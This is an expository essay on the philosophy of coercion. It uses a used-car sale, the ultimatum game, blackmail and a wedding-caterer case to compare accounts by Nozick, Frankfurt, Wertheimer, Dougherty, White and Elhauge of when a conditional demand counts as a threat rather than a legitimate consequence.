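# Threats and Legitimate Consequences: Judging When a Conditional Demand Asks for More Than a Fair Share

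## Conditional demands and what has to be judged

A conditional demand is a proposal of the form "do this, or I will do that". Landlords make such demands (pay the rent or leave), and so do unions, parents, governments and robbers. People call some of them threats and accept others as ordinary bargaining, although in every case one party attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusal to get agreement. The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman (2002), in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims*, traces the question of how to tell the two apart back at least to Aristotle and dates its modern revival to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Economists study the same kind of demand in trade, where "meet my price or I won't sell" is routine.

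Philosophers and game theorists often call any conditional demand a "threat", even a grocer's demand for payment, but in ordinary speech the word is usually an accusation. Here it has the accusing sense of a conditional demand that puts improper pressure on its target. Accounts of threats differ over what makes the pressure improper. A legitimate consequence is a disadvantage that the speaker may properly attach to refusing a demand. Much of the debate about threats appears in work on coercion, which Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines as the use of force or threats to control what a person does.

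### The parts of a conditional demand

Berman's standard form for a conditional demand is "Unless you x, I will y", where x is the act demanded and y is the act threatened. We call y the act threatened even when the demand turns out to be innocent. A speaker can leave both acts implicit and need not use the word "if". Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, counts "Your money or your life" and "Scream and I'll shoot" as conditional because the speaker makes plain which act the threat is aimed against.

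Sometimes the speaker doesn't say what the hearer is supposed to do. Schiller imagines four friends choosing a film. One of them loses the vote and says "I'm going home". The friend may be trying to change the vote, or may have remembered that the oven is on. Choosing a different film would persuade the friend to stay only in the first case. A speaker can also use a conditional sentence without demanding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* gives the example "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you". The hearer has no control over the rain, so the speaker isn't demanding that the hearer do anything.

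The link between the two acts has to run in both directions. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, points out that a threat of harm works only with an assurance, possibly unspoken, that the target can avoid the harm by complying. A victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. For this reason Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, calls the combination a biconditional proposal, made up of a conditional threat and a conditional offer. For example, "pay or I won't sell" implies "pay and it's yours." A critic can therefore object to the act threatened, the act offered in return, or the condition, which is what the speaker asks for.

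A warning looks like a conditional demand, but it states what the speaker would do even if they couldn't make a demand. A neighbour who says "turn the music down or I'll have to sleep at my sister's" may be bargaining or may simply be tired, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

### A used car and the terms of bargaining

Suppose a seller won't sell her used car for less than $5,000, and it is worth $8,000 to the only buyer. These amounts are their reservation prices, meaning the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay. At any price p between the two, the seller gains p − 5,000 and the buyer gains 8,000 − p, compared with not agreeing. Their total gain, called the surplus, is $3,000 whatever p is, so haggling within that range only changes how the $3,000 is divided.

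A party's fair share is the part of the surplus it is due under a stated rule or a norm that its group accepts. The simplest rule is equal division. It gives each side half of the $3,000 surplus, or $1,500, so the price of the car is $6,500.

The seller demands $7,500 "or no sale". At that price she gains $2,500 and the buyer gains $500, so she is asking for five sixths of the surplus.

Bargainers sometimes end up with a lopsided split even though nobody has behaved badly. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) describes a house owner, Aruna, who would sell for £50,000 or more, and a buyer, Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to split the £20,000 surplus equally and settle at about £60,000. If Mohan desperately needs a house and Aruna is in no hurry, Muthoo expects her to get nearly all of the surplus, at a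 price of around £69,000. Muthoo is predicting where bargainers will settle, not judging what either of them is due, so someone can think £69,000 is unfair without disputing the reasoning.

Two more terms describe what happens when talks fail. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement. In the car case, the seller keeps her car and the buyer keeps his money, so neither gains anything. An outside option is the best deal a party could make with someone else. In Muthoo's example of a married couple, the outside options are what each would get from a divorce, whereas the disagreement point in a quarrel over chores is normally staying married without cooperating much. In the basic version of the car case, neither party has an outside option because there is only one buyer and only one car available to him.

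This assumes that both reservation prices are known. In a real sale they seldom are, and the mistake can be large. A buyer who wrongly believed that the seller's lowest price was $7,000 would calculate a surplus of $1,000 and conclude that $7,500 was the equal split.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a laboratory version of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, both get what the proposer suggested. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. There is no counter-offer and no second round. Werner Güth and two students ran the first experiment and published it in 1982. According to Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth wanted the simplest possible model of bargaining, without factors that complicate face-to-face talks,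 such as physical attraction or prior acquaintance.

The proposer divides the sum p, keeping x and offering y to the responder, so that x + y = p. A responder who cares only about money should accept any y above zero, because any amount is better than nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest possible amount above zero and keeps the rest. This is the textbook prediction, but real responders often reject low offers.

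The textbook prediction also relies on more assumptions than it seems to. Suppose the responder plans to accept y or more and reject anything less, and the proposer knows it. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly y, and the responder then does best to accept. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so game theorists call this an equilibrium. As Güth and Kocher note, this works for every possible value of y, so any split of the money can result from an equilibrium. To predict that the proposer will offer only the smallest coin, one has to rule out plans to reject positive offers, on the ground that a responder who cares only about money would never carry them out. The responder's plan is also a conditional demand, because it attaches a loss to refusal just as the proposer's offer does: give me at least y, or we both go without.

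If the seller means "$7,500 or no sale" and will not consider a counter-offer, her demand is like an offer in an ultimatum game over $3,000, with the buyer as the responder who is offered $500. The comparison is imperfect because players in an experiment divide money the experimenter gave them, whereas the seller already owned the car.

### Changing the second half of the sentence

The ultimatum game fixes what happens if the responder refuses, so only the split can vary. Outside the laboratory, the person making the demand also chooses what happens after a refusal. With the price still at $7,500, the seller could end her demand with "or I sell to the dealer" or with "or I slash your tyres", meaning the tyres on the old car the buyer arrived in. Suppose new tyres would cost him $600, which he could not recover.

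| The seller's ending | Buyer's position if he refuses | Highest price he would sooner pay than refuse |
|---|---|---|
| "or no sale" | as before | $8,000 |
| "or I sell to the dealer" | as before | $8,000 |
| "or I slash your tyres" | $600 worse off | $8,600 |

The dealer's price makes no difference to the buyer, who goes home without the car either way, but it changes the seller's position. If the dealer pays $6,000, she has a real outside option and may only be saying what she plans to do. If the dealer pays $4,000, she would rather keep the car than sell it to the dealer, so she is bluffing.

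The threat to slash the buyer's tyres raises the most he would pay for the car from $8,000, which is what it is worth to him, to $8,600, because part of the price now buys safety for his tyres. Slashing them would not in itself benefit the seller. Schelling says that inflicting suffering in general gains nothing directly and, apart from revenge and sport, has no purpose except to influence what somebody does.

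Which of these is a threat, then, and does the answer depend on the act threatened, on the amount asked, or on both?

Whether a conditional demand counts as ordinary bargaining can't depend on the amount alone. In "$6,500 or I slash your tyres", the amount is exactly the equal-division price, but hardly anyone would call the demand ordinary bargaining.

The act threatened is a better candidate. Berman describes a general presumption that a conditional threat is permissible if the threatened act is permissible, and impermissible if it is not. He calls the permissible kind bargaining and the impermissible kind extortion. Whatever the price, this test allows the threat of "no sale" and rules out the threat involving the tyres. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, reaches a similar verdict on sales by considering the effect on the target.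 An offer to sell someone a book, at whatever price, leaves that person no worse off, so most people will agree that it is not coercive. If this is right, the seller may ask $7,500 or $7,999, and the buyer can object that the seller is greedy but not that the seller is making a threat.

The presumption has exceptions, the most famous being blackmail. On the common view, someone who learns that a husband is unfaithful may tell his wife but may not demand $10,000 from him for keeping quiet. Yet Berman observes that the blackmailer's proposal looks just like a seller's threat to withhold goods until the customer pays the price. One way to put the difference, Kiener reports, is that the threatened act may be legitimate on its own but "unduly connected" to the demand. Kiener's example is a person who threatens to report someone's crimes to the police unless the offender enrols in a clinical trial.

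What the speaker asks for can matter too, even when it isn't money. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, describes someone who will end a relationship unless their partner, who is desperately in love, breaks with a religious community. Anyone is free to end a relationship, but Garnett sets out to defend the common intuition that the partner who gives in has been coerced.

Cases like these are compatible with the view under test, which is that a demand is coercive when it seeks more than the share a culture treats as fair. On this view, among people who accept equal division, "$7,500 or no sale" is a threat and "$6,500 or no sale" is a legitimate consequence, though the seller threatens the same act in both. The view has trouble with "$6,500 or I slash your tyres", which is coercive even though the price is fair. A defender might answer that the seller is also charging for leaving the tyres alone,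 a service for which the fair price is nothing. That answer assumes the buyer's tyres were safe to begin with, so it already depends on a choice of starting point.

### Why the label matters

People draw practical conclusions from judging a demand coercive. Garnett lists three that philosophers commonly draw: the speaker acted wrongly, the target is not fully responsible for what he or she did under pressure, and a promise or consent given under pressure does not bind. A strong enough reason on the other side could defeat any of these conclusions.

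Garnett adapts a pair of cases from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. A private pharmacist asks $50 for a medicine that a customer urgently needs, which is a reasonable price that the customer can easily afford. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, asks for a $50 kickback. Each refuses to hand over the medicine without the money. The public pharmacist's customer could justifiably try to get the $50 back, but the private pharmacist's customer could not. Garnett attributes the difference to whether the customer already had a right to the medicine. This complicates judging demands by their size, since $50 is a fair price from the private pharmacist but $50 too much from the public one.

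The three conclusions need not all hold in the same case. Kiener considers a threat to break someone's window unless that person kills somebody. The threat is wrongful interference by any standard, but it doesn't excuse the killing. A person can therefore be threatened and still be responsible for giving in. Garnett adds that people sometimes use "coercion" to describe something bad in the target's life, subjection to another person's will, rather than wrongdoing. That may better describe the case of the partner with the ultimatum.

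Whether a demand is a threat also bears on whether to give in to it. Judged once and in isolation, paying $7,500 leaves the buyer $500 better off than refusing, whether or not the demand is a threat. But this comparison leaves out the effect of being expected to give in. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who expects the responder to accept any positive amount has no reason to offer more than the minimum. A buyer who knows that a demand is improper may have a reason to refuse and give up the $500, which he would not have if the seller were asking for no more than her fair share.

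The judgment itself goes in steps, and the order matters because the later ones use the results of the earlier:

1. Choose the baseline, the situation with which to compare the proposal to see whether it makes the target worse off. (Nozick's own candidates were the normally expected course of events and the morally required one.)
2. Ask whether the speaker would do the threatened act anyway, even if no demand could be made.
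3. Calculate the fair share under a stated rule, and find out what share the parties' own group treats as fair.
4. Compare the demand with that share, and set the result beside the way courts treat lawful threats that ask too much.

An honest buyer and seller can take all four steps and still disagree, because the seller may sincerely believe that $7,500 is fair. The buyer then has to work out why they judge the fair price differently and decide whether to pay, refuse or propose another price.

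## Step one: choosing the baseline

Suppose that for ten years the car seller has slashed the tyres of every visitor who parked on her street, and the whole town knows it. She can then present "$6,500 or I slash your tyres" as a favour, because a buyer who pays this fair price keeps tyres she would otherwise have slashed. Hardly anyone would accept that description, but rejecting it requires choosing a baseline.

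On the standard account, which goes back to Nozick, a threat is a proposal to make its target worse off than the baseline, and an offer is a proposal to make the target better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the baseline with whichever consequence the target likes less, that of complying or that of refusing. Suppose a robber will harm a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables. She likes being harmed less than losing her valuables, and people can normally keep their valuables without being harmed, so the robber is threatening her. Now suppose a salesman will provide a holiday only if the customer pays. She likes having no holiday less than paying for one, but people don't normally get holidays for free, so the salesman is making an offer.

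"$7,500 or no sale" is also an offer, because a buyer who goes home without the car is back where he started. "$6,500 or I slash your tyres" mixes an offer with a threat, since paying leaves the buyer better off than before and refusing leaves him worse off. Philosophers call such proposals "throffers". By this method they count as threats, because only the worse outcome is compared with the baseline.

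### What usually happens, what ought to happen, and what the speaker adds

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but those words are ambiguous. A parent who says "I expect you home by ten" may be predicting or laying down a rule. The statistical baseline is what usually happens, judging by the past, and the moral baseline is what ought to happen. The two coincide in the robbery, since people usually don't shoot passers-by and ought not to.

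The philosopher Harry Frankfurt disliked the statistical baseline because it shifts. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a university course handout on his work, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but he is making them a poorer offer, not a threat. Frankfurt proposed the subtraction baseline, which compares the demand with what would have happened if the speaker had never intervened. If the car seller wanted $6,500 last week and wants $7,500 today, the buyer may be disappointed, but he is no worse off than if he had never met her.

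Nozick devised a case in which the statistical and moral baselines give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer on the statistical baseline, because a slave who refuses gets only the beating he would have got anyway. On the moral baseline it is a threat, because nobody ought to beat the slave or own him. The subtraction baseline also makes it a threat if one removes the beating along with the proposal. If one removes only the words, the slave still gets his usual beating, and the proposal looks like an offer.

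The baselines divide differently in a drowning case. A passer-by finds a swimmer in trouble and proposes to rescue him for $10,000. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer's work from the same course, treats this as an offer by the statistical test, because the swimmer would otherwise drown. It is a threat by the moral test if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him. By simple subtraction it is an offer, because the swimmer would drown if the passer-by were absent. Subtraction would make it a threat if the passer-by had pushed the swimmer in.

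| Proposal | Against what usually happens | Against what ought to happen | Against what happens without the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do this or I beat you", to a slave the owner beats daily | offer | threat | threat, if the beating goes too |
| "$10,000 or I leave you to drown" | offer | threat, if there is a duty to rescue | offer, unless the price is unfair |
| "$7,500 or no sale" | offer | offer | offer |
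| "$6,500 or I slash your tyres" | threat | threat | threat |

The words "unless the price is unfair" come from an exception Frankfurt made. He thought that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat when the speaker has that person in his power. The person must have no other ready source of the benefit and must need it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and the speaker must ask an unfair or improper price. The drowning swimmer has no other rescuer and will die without this one, so whether the demand is a threat depends on whether $10,000 is too much to ask for a rescue.

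Here the size of a demand does help to make it a threat. Frankfurt also applied the idea to very small demands. A judge tells a convicted thief that he will go to prison for ten years unless he pays a fine of fifty dollars. The judge is threatening prison, but he is also making the thief an offer, because fifty dollars is so much less than he could fairly ask.

Frankfurt's exception is close to the fair-share view of coercion, but it covers far fewer cases. Although the car buyer can't buy from anyone else, he won't suffer a serious loss of welfare without the car. On Frankfurt's account, then, the seller could ask $7,999 and still be making an offer.

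### Letting the target choose

When the statistical and moral baselines disagree, Nozick says to use the one the target prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which nobody beats him, so the owner's proposal is a threat. If the drowning swimmer has a right to be saved, he too prefers the moral baseline, and the demand for $10,000 is a threat.

The rule doesn't always make the morally better arrangement the baseline. Frankfurt discussed a supplier who will give an addict drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. Suppose the supplier has always sold him the drugs for money. The addict prefers buying them to the morally better arrangement in which nobody supplies him, so the baseline is the usual sale, and compared with that the new demand is a threat.

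People generally prefer whichever baseline leaves them better off. When they do, Nozick's rule counts a proposal as a threat if it leaves the target worse off than at least one of the two baselines, so the rule favors the target when the baselines conflict.

The philosopher Michael Gorr saw no good reason to count the target's preference only when the baselines disagree, so he let it decide every case. But people can prefer almost anything. Workers would like wages without work and customers would like free electricity, so on Gorr's approach it seems coercive to fire a worker who shirks or cut off a customer who won't pay the bill. The car buyer would no doubt like the car for nothing, which would turn any price into a threat. Gorr himself accepted some odd results. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television and Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Gorr counts the proposal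 as coercive, according to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Wertheimer thought the right baseline depends on what a claim of coercion is meant to establish, and he added a phenomenological baseline, which is how the target sees his own position. A drowning man probably compares the $10,000 proposal with drowning, not with a right to free rescue, so he may welcome it even if it wrongs him. Choosing the baseline by its purpose seems sensible. The statistical baseline is useful to someone deciding whether to accept a proposal, because he needs to know what will happen if he refuses, but he needs the moral baseline to judge whether the speaker has wronged him.

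The fair-share view takes its standard from what a culture treats as fair. This standard is hard to classify because it can be discovered by observation, like the statistical baseline, but is also a norm for how people ought to behave. The slave case shows the danger of relying on it. Among slave owners who think daily beatings are acceptable, a master who proposes to skip one might count as generous by that standard.

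### Can an offer coerce?

If the drowning swimmer pays the passer-by $10,000 to rescue him, he is far better off than he would have been alone. Anyone who thinks the proposal is an offer but also that the passer-by coerces him has to accept that offers can coerce, as several philosophers do.

David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance. The wage keeps the worker alive, so compared with the situation just before the proposal, this is an offer. But if the worker is stuck there only because the employer stops anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because he compares it with what the worker could have had without that interference. The Stanford entry suggests that the disagreement may be mostly verbal, since the coercion here lies in the ban on boats. If the employer had no part in stranding the worker, Zimmerman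 would accuse him at most of exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of somebody's weakness.

In Joel Feinberg's best-known example, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill or the mother poor, but Feinberg still called the offer coercive because she must either comply or suffer something unacceptable. He granted that the offer also gives her an option she didn't have before. Wertheimer thought there was no single right answer to whether the millionaire is making a threat or an offer, since that depends on the baseline.

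An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Joan McGregor's view that comparing "better off" with "worse off" leaves out the power one party has over the other. She holds that a stronger bargainer coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of the weaker party's dependence and of its own ability to affect whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil. In her view, it doesn't matter how the imbalance arose. Her conditions resemble Frankfurt's, but she doesn't separately require that the demand be unfair.

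### Must coercion be wrong?

The choice of baseline is part of a wider dispute over whether "coercion" is a moral term. On moralised accounts, a proposal must be morally illegitimate to count as coercive. On Wertheimer's version, the speaker must propose to make the target worse off than the target ought to be, which often means violating a right, and the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but may have a reasonable alternative to committing a murder. Berman's presumption, that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do, is also moralised.

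Non-moralised accounts define coercion without judging anyone's conduct. Zimmerman relies on what would happen without the speaker's interference, and Feinberg on how much pressure the target feels. Anderson asks whether the speaker uses a power to enforce decisions about what another person will do, typically by force or violence.

Defenders of moralised accounts point out that they fit ordinary judgments about pairs of cases. As Kiener notes, an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing the employee, whereas "fulfil your duties or I will fire you" seems unobjectionable, although the same job is at stake. Non-moralised accounts fit some other judgments poorly. On Feinberg's account, a person terrified of being patted on the back could be coerced by the threat of a pat, and an extremely tempting offer could coerce as much as a threat does.

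The best argument on the non-moralised side comes from Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, which compares a gunman robbing a passer-by with a police officer who points a gun at the robber and orders him to stop. The officer may be entirely in the right, but the technique is much the same. Anderson argues that we need a word for the technique, whoever uses it, because otherwise it is hard to explain why the state may stop private groups from using it to enforce even noble aims.

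This disagreement is partly about words. One can call the officer's order coercive in Anderson's sense and still deny that it is a threat, if a threat has to put improper pressure on its target. On that definition, the risk of being shot is a legitimate consequence of refusing to stop.

The charge of circularity is more fundamental. People want to say that the robber acts wrongly because he coerces his victim. But if "coerces" just means "wrongfully pressures", this explanation assumes the wrongness it is meant to explain.

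In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) replies to a version of this charge. A victim agrees to be pinched because a bully threatens to smash the victim's glasses otherwise. Dougherty says that this consent is invalid because the bully got it by a wrongful threat. Whether the bully may use such a threat to influence the victim is a separate question from whether the consent gives permission to pinch. We can answer the question about the threat with a general account of wrongful ways to influence people that doesn't mention consent, so the reasoning isn't circular.

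This reply works well for broken glasses, because smashing them is wrong whether or not anyone threatens it. It helps less with blackmail or "no sale", where the speaker is allowed to do the threatened act, so on a moralised account the wrong must lie somewhere else.

### Modest demands that still coerce

Dougherty's Boycott and Slander cases both involve a customer called Uncool who wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In Boycott, Uncool tells the owner that they will otherwise stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In Slander, Uncool says that they will otherwise spread false rumours, which would also cost the club $1,000. The club can't afford the loss, so the owner lets Uncool in in both cases.

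Dougherty judges the owner's consent valid in Boycott and invalid in Slander. Uncool asks for the same thing in both, the same amount of money is at stake, and the owner chooses just as voluntarily. The difference is that customers may take their business elsewhere but may not spread lies about the club.

It makes no difference how modest the demand is. Suppose Uncool offers to pay whatever the club charges everyone else for the VIP area. The demand is still coercive if Uncool backs it with a threat of slander. Dougherty also imagines a terrorist who demands only that a farmer submit to a pinch, and threatens to set off a bomb in the city centre if the farmer refuses.

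White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, gives an example in which the target may already owe what the speaker wants. A supervisor tells an employee to hand in his reports by the end of the day. She may threaten to fire him if he doesn't, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. This counts against explaining coercion by the pressure on the target, since the permissible threat puts more pressure on the employee than the improper one.

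These demands coerce people without asking for too much, like the tyre threat with its fair price. The fair-share view can therefore be right only if asking for too much is one of several ways to coerce people.

Dougherty's own explanation, the Complaint Principle, allows several ways of choosing the baseline. Under this principle, consent is normally invalid if it results from someone attaching a penalty to refusal and the person consenting has a legitimate complaint about how the penalty affects their incentives. The club owner can complain about the prospect of slander but not about the prospect of losing a customer. The fair-share view has to show whether a buyer can complain about "no sale" on the grounds that the price is too high.

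### What is wrong with making the threat

It still isn't obvious why threatening a wrongful act, as opposed to doing it, should be wrong. In White's opening example, Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu "or you'll be sorry". Brown stays away, so Green never attacks him.

White answers that Green has pushed a responsibility onto Brown. Green is responsible for making sure that she doesn't assault people. She refuses that responsibility when she makes the assault depend on where Brown goes, and she leaves him to prevent it by staying away. She has given him a reason to stay away that he should never have had to consider.

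This also separates a threat from a friendly warning. Someone who tells you that Ralph punches people who mention his nose gives you the same reason to keep quiet, but isn't shirking any responsibility of their own.

White doesn't think the threatened act has to be wrong for the threat to be objectionable. A man who says he will burn the only copy of his book manuscript unless a woman goes out with him has the right to burn it, but he makes her responsible for protecting him from his own folly. A blackmailer may be free to tell a wife about her husband's affair. But telling her will cause a lot of pain, so he ought to consider whether that pain is justified. Instead, he lets the decision depend on whether the husband pays. White thinks it less objectionable to say "confess to her or I'll tell her myself", because someone who says this may still be taking the decision seriously.

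Ordinary bargaining passes this test. White finds nothing wrong with a car buyer who threatens to go elsewhere unless the dealer includes an extended warranty. The buyer has no duty to buy from that dealer, so he isn't passing one of his own duties to the dealer. The same seems true of a private seller who says "no sale".

Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, rejects the idea that a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. He points out that picking someone's pocket is wrong, but a threat to do it is feeble because the target can guard the wallet. A defender can answer that the threat would be wrong if it were credible. Anderson thinks this concedes his point, because whatever makes a threat credible then helps make it wrong.

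Anderson also compares bluffs with false warnings. If a liar tells you that a third person is planning to attack you, the liar has deceived you. If the liar falsely says, "I am going to attack you", that may be a criminal assault. The liar doesn't intend to attack you in either case, so a wrongful intention can't explain the difference. Anderson attributes it to power. A threat is credible only if the speaker seems able and willing to do harm and the target can't easily escape or retaliate. Speakers often borrow this power from others. A mugger, for example, relies on what earlier muggers have done.

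The argument about bluffing is strong against anyone who bases the wrong on the speaker's intention. It is weaker against White, who uses a similar argument himself. A bluffer who says "talk or I'll break your finger" still makes the finger's safety depend on the target. Anderson's account seems better at explaining why some threats of wrongful acts hardly matter. On both accounts, it can be wrong to threaten something one is free to do, so the car seller isn't cleared merely because she is free to keep her car.

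### When the threat is only to refuse a deal

The economist Friedrich Hayek described a case in which keeping one's property does look coercive. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes his example of a spring in an oasis, where people settle assuming they will always be able to buy water at a reasonable price. Then a second spring dries up, and they must do whatever the remaining spring's owner demands or die of thirst. Hayek called this "a clear case of coercion", but he limited the claim to supplies that people can't do without.

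The economist Murray Rothbard disagreed in an essay published by the Mises Institute. He argued that the owner didn't poison the competing springs, and may refuse to sell or may charge whatever customers will pay.

Hayek and Rothbard use different baselines. Hayek's settlers expected water at a reasonable price, so a ruinous price leaves them worse off than they expected to be. Rothbard looks at what the owner has done to them, which is nothing. The moral baseline won't settle the matter until we decide whether the owner has a duty to sell and, if so, at what price.

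The used car case involves no emergency like the one in the desert. The seller may lawfully refuse to sell, and the buyer can live without the car. Calling her demand a threat requires explaining why asking for five sixths of the surplus is improper when asking for half is not, and no baseline considered so far provides that explanation. The comparison with "no sale" also assumes that the seller would keep the car if the buyer refused, and she may be saying so only to get a better price.

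## Step two: asking whether the threatened act would happen anyway

The second step is to ask whether the speaker would do the threatened act if she had no way to demand anything. The car seller's lowest price is $5,000, so when she says "$7,500 or no sale," she is threatening to do something she would rather not do. If the buyer offered $7,000, she would gain $2,000 by accepting and nothing by keeping the car. A seller with another customer waiting at $7,500 could say the same words and mean them. The difference between the two sellers is factual, so we can investigate it without deciding what either ought to do.

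### Threats and warnings in game theory

Game theory textbooks define a threat by its payoffs, and the term implies no accusation. Alice threatens Bob when she says that if he does a certain thing, she will respond with an act that harms them both. If the act would benefit her, Bob should expect it anyway, and mentioning it only informs him. In Schiller's cinema example, the friend who says "I'm going home" to change the vote is making a threat in this sense, because Schiller notes that nobody, including the friend, wants that outcome.

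The harm to the speaker also makes threats hard to believe. According to the game theory entry on the economics website Econlib, carrying out a threat generally harms the speaker, so a rational speaker whose threat has failed would rather drop it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) reserves "threat" for acts that the speaker would plainly prefer not to carry out, and suggests "warning" for those the speaker would have reason to carry out anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. The warning can benefit both of them, since a trespasser who didn't know the landowner would call the police can leave in time. For the threat to work, the landowner has to convince the trespasser that he has given up the choice not to shoot. In Schelling's more extreme example, a man threatens to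 blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window.

Schelling wanted to explain how threats work and drew no conclusion about which ones are improper. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge turned a similar distinction into a test of coercion.

### The contrived-threat test

Elhauge calls a threat contrived if the speaker would not have done the threatened act had they been unable to make any threat. If they would have done it anyway, they are giving an "uncontrived warning". Neither the wording nor the speaker's motive determines which it is, although a speaker with no other reason to do the act probably wouldn't have done it. Elhauge applies the test only to threats of lawful acts, such as refusing a sale, because a threat to break the law, for example by slashing tyres, is improper anyway.

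He develops the test for demands to change an existing contract. Suppose a caterer has agreed to cook for a wedding for $3,000. The job costs her $2,400, and the dinner is worth $6,000 to the couple. The day before the wedding, she demands $4,000 "or I won't come". The couple can't find another caterer in time and can't realistically hope to recover their loss in court. (If they could recover all of it, they could safely refuse.) In one version, she has nothing else to do that day. In the other, a company has offered her a job on which she would make $1,200.

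| Outcome | Caterer's gain, no other job | Caterer's gain, with the other job | Couple's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cooks for $4,000 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| She cooks for $3,000 | $600 | $600 | $3,000 |
| She doesn't come | $0 | $1,200 | $0 |

In both versions the caterer likes the modified deal best, or she wouldn't be asking for it. The couple prefer the original price to the new one, and the new one to having no dinner. The versions differ only in how the caterer ranks the other two outcomes. Write M for the modified deal, C for the existing contract and T for the threatened act:

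- With the other job, she ranks them M > T > C. She would leave even if she couldn't ask for more money, so she is giving a warning.
- Without the other job, she ranks them M > C > T. If she couldn't ask for more, she would cook for $3,000, so her threat is contrived.

Now suppose a court refuses to enforce any promise of extra money, and everyone knows it. The caterer with another job leaves. She makes $1,200 instead of $1,600, and the couple get nothing instead of $2,000, so the rule hurts both sides. (She would have stayed for anything over $3,600, and Elhauge has a separate argument about demands for more than is needed.) The caterer without another job cooks at the agreed price, which leaves the couple $1,000 better off than if they had given in.

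On the wedding day, the rule costs that second caterer $1,000. Elhauge argues that she still benefits from it when she is looking for work, because couples who expected her to raise the price at the last minute would offer her less to begin with. They would also be less willing to spend money on a wedding that depended on her.

Elhauge argues that worthwhile changes to a contract can still happen under this rule, because a change that increases the total gain never needs a contrived threat. Suppose the caterer would save $500 by serving dinner an hour earlier, and the change would cost the couple $200 in inconvenience. She can offer them $300 to agree, and both sides come out ahead. If the change would cost the couple more than it saves her, no payment would leave both sides better off, but then the change reduces the total gain and is better avoided.

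A contrived threat can also fail. If the couple wrongly think the caterer is bluffing, she may stay away, leaving her $600 and them $3,000 worse off than under the original contract. Even if they are right, they have had a quarrel the day before their wedding.

The test also covers exaggeration. If the caterer has an even chance of getting the other job and says so, she is giving the couple accurate information. If she says she will certainly leave, Elhauge counts the threat as contrived because she is overstating the chance that she will leave.

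### What the test leaves out

This test is much simpler than Nozick's because it has no moral baseline. It therefore counts the slave owner's proposal to skip a beating as a warning. The same goes for the car seller who has slashed every visitor's tyres for ten years. The beating and the tyre-slashing are wrongs of a kind Elhauge excludes, but his reply to Nozick applies to them too: if the law forbids someone to bargain over an immoral act they would otherwise commit, they will commit it, so the remedy is to penalise the act itself.

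That is a good reason to let the slave hear the proposal, but the owner may still be wronging him. An observer who knows only that the beating would have happened anyway can't tell whether the proposal is a legitimate consequence or a threat in the accusing sense.

In Elhauge's account of blackmail, a warning can also be objectionable. Most blackmailers would gain nothing by telling the secret and collected the evidence only to sell their silence, so their threats are contrived. A reporter who asks for money to drop a story they would otherwise publish is giving a warning, and both the reporter and the subject may prefer a payment to publication. But the payment keeps the information from other people. If the information concerns a crime, Elhauge thinks the public's interest in knowing outweighs the interests of the two parties.

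The test also requires judging what would have happened without the threat, which is harder when the motive is emotional. If the caterer is so angry with the couple that she would stay away whatever they paid, her statement is in principle a warning. But anger is easy to fake, and people can work themselves into a rage because it makes them more convincing. Elhauge therefore thinks courts are right to want an objective reason for the threatened act, such as a better offer, even though this means ignoring some sincere, angry warnings.

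### Why a contrived threat can be credible

A threat can be both contrived and credible. It is contrived if the speaker wouldn't have done the act in a world without threats, and credible, rather than a bluff, if the speaker would carry it out after the target refused. Making the threat can itself give the speaker a reason to go through with it.

One way to make a threat believable when carrying it out in full would be ruinous is to carry it out in stages. Suppose a builder stops work halfway through a house and demands an extra $5,000. Abandoning the job would ruin him, but each day he stays away costs him only $100, while the owner pays $500 a day for somewhere else to live. Each morning the builder can reasonably expect the owner to give in soon, so another day's delay seems worthwhile. He wouldn't have stayed away for any of those days if he couldn't have asked for the money. Schelling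 describes the same tactic in foreign aid, where a donor who would never cut off a country completely can plausibly threaten to reduce its payments a little for each misuse of funds.

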